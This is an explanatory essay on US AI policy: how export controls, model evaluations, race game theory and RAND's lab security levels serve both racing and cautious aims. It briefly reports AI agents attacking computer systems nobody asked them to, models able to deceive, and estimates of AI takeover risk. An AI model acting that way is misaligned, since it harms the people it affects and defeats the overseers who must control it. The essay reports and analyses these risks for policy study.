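# AI policies that serve both racing and caution, and how to classify them

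## What racing and caution mean in US AI policy

People who debate US policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to start from one of two aims, racing or caution. Racing is policy meant to make a country's AI more advanced than its rivals', by speeding up its own development, slowing theirs, or both. Caution is policy meant to lower the chance of serious harm from advanced AI by slowing, testing, restricting or securing it. Some of the main measures under debate in Washington have supporters in both groups.

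Senators voiced both aims on 3 December 2026 at *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. The smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China prompted the hearing, and the only witness was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The chairman, Republican Tim Scott, said that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and that "losing this race is not an option", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. The two agreed on chips, with Scott saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren said she had yet to meet an American of either party who thought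 China's military should be able to use American AI.

Warren opened the line about China's military with the words "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", which implies that a person could share her view of chips without wanting to slow AI. But she has also linked the two subjects, as in a June 2026 release (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) where she warned in a single sentence of AI's growing risks and of the millions of chips going to China. In September she backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). She will probably take over the committee in January, according to *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026). The chair would then pass from a senator who wants to win the race to one who wants a pause, but the committee's position on chips might hardly change.

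### Terms and agencies

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Producing the weights is expensive, but copying them costs little and lets someone else run the model without repeating the training.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Because chips are physical goods, a government can count them and stop them at a border. Their owners can also rent them out over the internet, so a developer in one country can use chips in another. At the hearing, Scott complained that Chinese developers were doing this through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Feith (2026), a witness before the same committee in June, listed talent, capital, energy, data and compute as the factors in the contest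 with China, and thought compute was likely to be decisive. Feith also said that the United States and its allies have a substantial advantage in compute, largely because of export controls.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. "Superintelligence" normally means something further off, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

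On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever they had written AI. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. A federal notice about "super intelligence chips" therefore concerns ordinary AI chips, while a senator who wants to ban superintelligence means the hypothetical kind. If such a ban used the order's definition, it would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep the older term, and Giella found both terms in use on departments' websites.

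The two agencies that matter most here are both part of the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country and who may receive them. It describes its mission as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, and promoting American leadership in strategic technology. By November 2026 BIS had adopted the new vocabulary, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" throughout. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models.

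Congress passes the laws that BIS enforces, funds both agencies and questions officials and executives in hearings. Members often attach AI measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress reliably passes it. Several chip bills were candidates for attachment in December 2026, and Warren said she was working to get them passed before the year ended (YubaNet, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026). Presidents can also act alone by executive order, and much of US AI policy has been made that way.

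### Two kinds of racing

One way to race is to raise the pace at which the most advanced AI improves, whoever builds it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2026, takes this view in its opening lines, which credit the American lead to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump's earlier order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, says the country is in a race for "global technology dominance" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). On this view, the government helps by removing rules and investing.

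The other way is to lengthen the lead, which is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, usually measured in months. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind America's. Anthropic, in a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, writes that the task is largely to avoid wasting an existing advantage or making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This means keeping chips and secrets from a rival, which doesn't require American labs to go any faster.

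Racers also disagree about what winning means. Huang told the senators that America must win the global AI competition, and the first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Another is that America should get the best chips first, and more of them than anyone else. Scott had said earlier that the race was "not simply about market share". Huang's first principle is a reason to sell chips widely abroad, while Scott's view of the race is a reason to refuse some of those sales. Knowing only that both men want America to win is therefore not enough to predict where either would stand on a chip bill.

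Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the notion of a lead, asking which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. This criticism has some force against estimates like Chan's, which rest on benchmarks for skills such as mathematics and coding. A gap of months on those benchmarks doesn't show how the two countries compare in factories, energy or engineers, which Bauschard thinks the talk of a race neglects.

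### Three kinds of caution

The most direct form of caution is to slow everyone down. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, is its best-known advocate in Congress. His September 2026 bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). That month he also urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Because the treaty would also bind China, it would not require America to fall behind.

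Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which is to slow the improvement of models without halting training. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei also responds to an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He grants that this was a fair objection in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation.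 According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), one of them is a legal "speed limit" on AI building the next AI.

A second form of caution restricts who has dangerous models without slowing AI development. If a model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the danger grows with the number of groups that can run it without safeguards. Better security at the labs can reduce that number, and so can refusing to sell chips to certain buyers. Such policies often use the language of racing. The June 2026 order makes it US policy to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). Although this wording is about protecting trade secrets, security that keeps out a rival's spies will also hinder criminals.

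The third form is to find dangers early through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The June order also provides for this. Developers can volunteer to let the government preview powerful new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Amodei would go further and place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Testing alone doesn't slow a lab or restrict access to a model. Its effect on safety depends on what the lab or the government does about a bad result.

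A government can adopt one of these forms and reject another. The order that opens by praising light regulation also arranges for early testing and protection against theft, so it combines a faster pace with early warning and restricted access. Labeling it simply as racing or cautious would miss most of that.

### A longer lead with a slower pace

Lead and pace measure different things and don't always change together. Suppose capability is measured in points, and the front-runner and its rival each gain 10 a month, with the rival 60 points behind. The lead is six months, because the front-runner was at the rival's current level six months ago. The table shows the lead a year later under four invented sets of speeds.

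| What happens | Front-runner's gain per month | Rival's gain per month | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 points | 10 points | 6 months |
| Both speed up | 12 points | 12 points | 5 months |
| The front-runner slows alone | 8 points | 10 points | 4.5 months |
| Both slow, the rival by more | 8 points | 5 points | 12 months |

In the last row, the most advanced AI improves a fifth more slowly than before, and the lead doubles. In the second row, everyone speeds up and the lead gets shorter because the same 60 points take less time to cover. Real progress does not come in equal steps, and a rival that copies the front-runner's methods will speed up or slow down along with it, but a longer lead is still compatible with a slower pace.

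Some people in the debate want both racing and caution. Stan reported that Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, called in September 2026 for executive action to slow AI down and for the United States to cut China off from American chips. Amodei claims that a coordinated strategy would allow more time for safety work without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". He runs a company that would gain if its competitors had to slow down alongside it, which is a reason to check the claim, though not to dismiss it.

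It matters a great deal whether a slowdown is coordinated, because a country that slows alone while its rival continues loses ground. Critics fear this outcome, shown in the third row of the table, and Leavy (2026) raises the objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. To avoid it, the country needs either an agreement that binds the rival or a way to slow the rival without one. Sanders's treaty would be such an agreement. Chip controls are the best-known candidate for slowing a rival without an agreement, and a racer who cares about the lead would also ask for them.

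### Four shared measures

A shared measure is a policy that supporters of racing and supporters of caution both endorse, each for their own reasons. Four dominate the US debate. The first is protecting frontier labs from espionage, so that nobody steals model weights or the methods behind them. The second is government testing for biological and cyber risk, which is meant to reveal whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The third is location verification, which means any method of checking that a chip is in the place specified in its export licence. The fourth is controls on chip exports and remote computing, which govern who may buy advanced chips and who may rent them from abroad.

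People still constantly describe governments, parties and national strategies as "racing" or "cautious", a habit reinforced by documents such as the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. If the main policy tools serve both aims, it is unclear what these labels add. They may describe only a supporter's motive, in which case Scott and Warren can vote for the same bill and we learn nothing more from the labels. The labels would be more informative if racers and cautious people wanted different versions of the same measure, or if they disagreed once a measure began to slow the United States itself.

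## How one measure can lengthen a lead and change the danger

An AI policy can change a country's lead, or the danger from AI, by affecting four things: how fast the country develops AI, how fast its rival does, how far dangerous models spread to others, and how much is known about the risks. Most policies affect more than one of these, and the effects can work against each other.

The pace at home is how fast a country's own labs improve their models. A faster pace lengthens the country's lead unless the rival speeds up too, but it leaves less time to learn how to control one generation of models before the next arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which three competing labs take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on how much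 compute each lab puts into research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe along the way from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

Slowing a rival lengthens the leader's lead even if the leader's own development doesn't change. It also lowers the danger if the rival's systems would have been unsafe, or if the leader uses the extra time to take more care. But it can raise the danger if the rival starts taking risks to catch up.

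Spread is the number of other people who can run a dangerous model. If criminals steal a model's weights, the danger grows but the lead stays the same, because they are not competing to build the next model. If a rival government steals them, the lead also shrinks. Better security at a lab therefore limits both spread and the rival's pace, though it may also slow the lab's own staff a little.

Knowledge of the risks, meaning what developers and governments know about how a model could cause harm, changes nothing until somebody acts on it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In this model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing becomes rational for both states once they regard a loss of control as bad enough. But an evaluation that found a model less dangerous than people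 had feared would be a reason to go faster.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask how careful competing teams will be when each wants to build the first powerful AI. Much of the later theory starts from their model.

Each team has a capability, c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the probability of disaster because the losers never finish their AIs.

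A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

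In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the lead, Δ, is the gap between them, measured here in capability, not months. A team with a lead of 0.3 can take 0.3 more in precautions than its rival and still finish level.

If the front-runner chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. That would also be its chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff from winning would be about s − Δ. If the rival holds back instead, the front-runner succeeds with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is then s(1 − e). Holding back is the better choice when

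s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The front-runner can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e without tempting the rival to undercut it. Any higher and it would lose the race, and any lower and it would be running a risk for nothing. Safety cannot go above 1, so the result is

front-runner's safety level = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1

chance of disaster = 1 − the front-runner's safety level.

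Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a shorter argument. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a limiting case of a more general model. They also give the rival's safety level, which is 1 − e times the front-runner's. Below the cap, the two scores are then equal, so the front-runner can't take more care without falling behind.

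Suppose that enmity is 0.8 and a measure raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.6. The front-runner's safety level rises from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 0.75 (0.6/0.8), and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 25%. When the front-runner's safety level is 0.75, the rival gains nothing by overtaking it. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety level to 0.15, for an expected payoff of 0.15, and it can get the same payoff (0.75 × 0.2) by letting the front-runner win. A racer would support this measure because it lengthens the lead, as would a cautious person because it makes disaster less likely.

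A different measure might raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but anger the rival, increasing enmity from 0.6 to 1. The front-runner's safety level then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. A racer who looked only at the lead would call this a success. Below the cap, the danger falls only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Here the lead grew by a third and enmity by two-thirds. The measure would have reduced the danger only if enmity had stayed below 0.8.

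The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the rival's, because the rival decides whether to undercut. A government that isn't hostile could still end up cutting corners if its rival is hostile.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the chance of disaster for more than two teams, and for teams that know less about one another. The table gives the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

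| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. When everyone's capability is known, extra competitors make it more likely that one team is close behind the leader, so the leader has less of a lead to give up for safety. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

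Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own, because none can tell whether a rival is close enough to make cutting corners worthwhile. Enmity partly determines whether teams are in more danger when they know only their own capability or when they know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

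In the model, information means knowing who is ahead. It doesn't include knowledge of the risks, because every team already knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. Real measures can provide both kinds of knowledge at once. For example, a lab may learn from a published evaluation that its AI system is dangerous, and a rival may learn how good the system is.

Economists who study commercial labs also find that more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. The paper also identifies a market size above which firms race to AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it. In Gan's model, each added lab may do somewhat less research, but the total risk still rises.

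### Luck, and laggards who cut corners

In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use a variable called decisiveness, which is how much a better performance improves the odds of winning. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve those odds, so states are more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high where a new technology improves on an existing one. This describes frontier AI fairly well, since each model builds on the last.

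Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In other races, the danger avoided when states discover a wide gap and compete less hard outweighs the danger added when they discover a narrow gap and rush.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a narrow lead in satellites, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority for an American programme he had allowed to drift. A few cases chosen to illustrate a model can't confirm it, but the missile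 case shows that a country can race to catch a rival that isn't ahead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, raises a more serious difficulty. It models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. In a very hostile race, a capable laggard will use it even while behind, and the shared danger then falls if the laggard catches up. This contradicts the two-team formula, in which a longer lead never increases the danger because the laggard never wins, so its carelessness can't hurt anyone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can lead states to take more risks with it, which may cancel some or all of the benefit.

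*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about laggards. The researchers paired up volunteers and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

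Exploratory analysis also found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more than players who were ahead. The first pattern held in every version of the analysis. The second was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The experiment therefore gives better support to the idea that one competitor's recklessness encourages the other's than to the idea that those who are behind are more reckless. The setback in the experiment also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect both sides.

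### Whether denial provokes a rival

People who oppose denying things to a rival often argue that the rival will respond by racing harder. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its advocates may overestimate the prize. They are responding to the usual case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would probably encourage secrecy.

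In the two-team formula, provocation raises enmity, and the harm it can do depends on how hostile the rival already is. If enmity is 0.5, denial could double it, and the lead would also have to double to keep the danger the same. If enmity is already 0.9, it can rise only to 1, and any increase in the lead of more than 11% makes up for that. The argument about provocation is therefore weaker for someone who thinks China's government already considers an American victory almost as bad as a disaster.

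Supporters of denial usually say that China would race anyway. Roussel and colleagues recount one such argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. After a public call in October 2025 to ban superintelligence, the institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is evidence that a large Chinese company wants to compete, but it doesn't show what China would do without provocation, because the United States had already been restricting chip exports for years.

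The kind of denial probably matters too. Guarding a lab's secrets keeps a rival from getting something it had no right to, while an export ban takes away goods it used to buy. A leader can also offer something in return. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

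### Spending a lead

In the 2013 model, a lead makes the leader safer because the leader always uses its whole advantage for precautions. In practice, a leader could instead use the advantage to make money, build weapons or try to get further ahead. The safety case for lengthening a lead therefore depends on the leader being willing to use it for precautions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of years instead of months would give the United States room to slow down at the most dangerous stage and get safety right.

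Dario Amodei's case for export controls has changed over time. In a January 2025 essay, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he argued for keeping a lead, hoping that a temporary one might become durable because AI can help build better AI. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted tighter chip controls together with compulsory outside testing and a government able to block the release of dangerous models. His September call to slow frontier AI development goes further towards using up the lead.

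Keeping a lead conflicts with using it to slow down if the rival continues at full speed, because each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. Amodei gives a strong reason to keep the lead, writing that a country three years behind a rival with powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A government that believed this might find it hard to give up even six months of its lead.

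The benefit of a year's delay depends on how much people learn during it. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means living longer with the models already in use. If people learned nothing from safety research, and the danger came only from having such models in use, slowing down would increase the total risk.

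*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a self-interested leader might stop. It models two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then spends its lead by pausing until either the threshold or the follower catches up. When the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible, and racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is high. Restraint is also harder to sustain if a firm can hide what it has built, because it can get further ahead before the other responds.

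Roussel and colleagues find a similar situation between states. When two states are nearly level, both race. When the gap is wider and losing control would be harmful enough, the leading state may pause while the other keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. A lead can make a pause rational for the leading state, but the pause may not make the world safer.

Others doubt that any leader would slow down in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but reads an earlier Amodei essay as a commitment to race because others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's September proposal answers part of this criticism, but it is a proposal for everyone to slow down, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do alone.

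A country's lead is also different from a lab's lead. The best American lab might be a year ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of the next American lab, and its managers have to worry about the shorter lead. In the two-team formula, that lab has a small Δ however far behind China is. Gan finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace of a common rule on its own, its competitors slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. To trade some of its national lead for safety, the United States would probably need a rule that binds all its frontier labs.

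Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated how much more willingness to act would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his figures, which are tentative personal estimates. He puts the risk at about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, he puts it at about 7%. These estimates suggest that a longer lead would be worth much less to a country whose companies behaved as in Plan D.

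The most detailed proposal of this kind gets its extra time from an agreement instead of a lead. *AI 2040*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project, describes American and Chinese action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the plan a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI under present race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A lead could still be useful under such an agreement because a follower that breaks the deal must first close the gap, which gives the leader time to respond (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026).

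### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple, and mention uncertain information and unequal enmity as possible refinements. For judging policy, a larger gap is that the model leaves out the pace of AI, since each team's capability is fixed and everyone chooses a safety level once. Two countries could have the same lead at very different speeds, and the formula would give them the same chance of disaster. Gan's figures of 18 and 69 months show how much the formula might miss.

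The model represents spread only as an increase in the number of competitors. A criminal group that uses a stolen AI system to attack a hospital isn't in the race, and no safety level chosen by the winner would account for that attack. The model also leaves out harm from the losers' systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care.

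A Lawfare article argues that AI competition lacks the finish line a race needs, since military capabilities keep accumulating, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If that is right, a subsidy or sweeping deregulation could speed up AI development both at home and in the rival country. The lead would hardly change, and both countries would reach dangerous systems sooner.

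## Protecting frontier AI labs from espionage

Lab security can keep rivals from catching up as quickly and limit the spread of dangerous models, so it appeals to both racers and cautious people. How much it helps either group depends on what thieves could take and which thieves a lab can stop.

### What thieves could take

A model's weights are the most direct target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense. They need only chips to run the model and a description of its structure, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They can also use the model without the restrictions and monitoring a lab applies to customers.

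A rival that steals the front-runner's weights erases its lead as soon as the copying finishes. In the earlier example, the rival would gain the 60 points it lacked, and no later improvement in security could reverse that. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and might not know how to build the next one, so the front-runner could pull ahead again. This is less reassuring if the stolen model can do AI research itself. Harjas (2026) warns in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would erase America's advantage at the worst possible moment.

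Thieves could also take training methods, which the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. A stolen method doesn't close the gap immediately, because the rival still has to train a model with it, but it can speed up work on every model the rival builds afterwards. Methods are also harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a brief conversation can reveal one.

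A lab's plans and discoveries are worth stealing too. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects sensitive data. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that an adversary who obtained these discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of data, and it wouldn't need the models that made them.

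The possible thieves range from lone hackers to intelligence services, and can include the lab's own employees. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to do so.

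### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of lab security uses a scale that RAND introduced in a 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

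| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the protection it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
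| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone, very strict limits on suppliers |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. Extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

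Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the lab time to notice. The same limit would not protect a training technique that fits in an email. Even for weights, RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously hamper legitimate use.

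The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the levels meant for state attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is therefore more useful for identifying which protections a lab lacks than for predicting whether a particular government could break in.

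RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. But that community has trouble protecting its own networks. In December 2026, US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

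AI also changes which attackers belong in which class. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. Criminals with such a model could do things that RAND expected only of states. A lab that stayed at SL3 while these models spread would gradually become less safe.

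### Where the labs stand in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, Faisal reports.

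However, Anthropic doesn't claim much more in its own August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that report, the company's current protections guard against criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. We can therefore be fairly confident that no leading lab has reached SL4, even if the outside reviewers got some details wrong.

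Two incidents in 2026 show how intruders gain access to AI labs' systems. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They could use that model for about two weeks, though they never had the weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach. In July, the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. This shows that the accounts were a weak point, and Harjas considers it proof that a state could easily steal the lab's secrets, but it doesn't show that an intruder could get terabytes of weights out.

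The labs have improved their security, which was weak to begin with. According to *Security*, a talk from May 2025, labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. Constantin reports that by late 2026, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff could not enter. Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its own employees.

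Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first standard for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. According to MATS, a research training programme, Lisa Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs and hopes to make security against nation-states achievable by 2028. Labs will have trained several more generations of models by then if AI improves as quickly as many of them expect.

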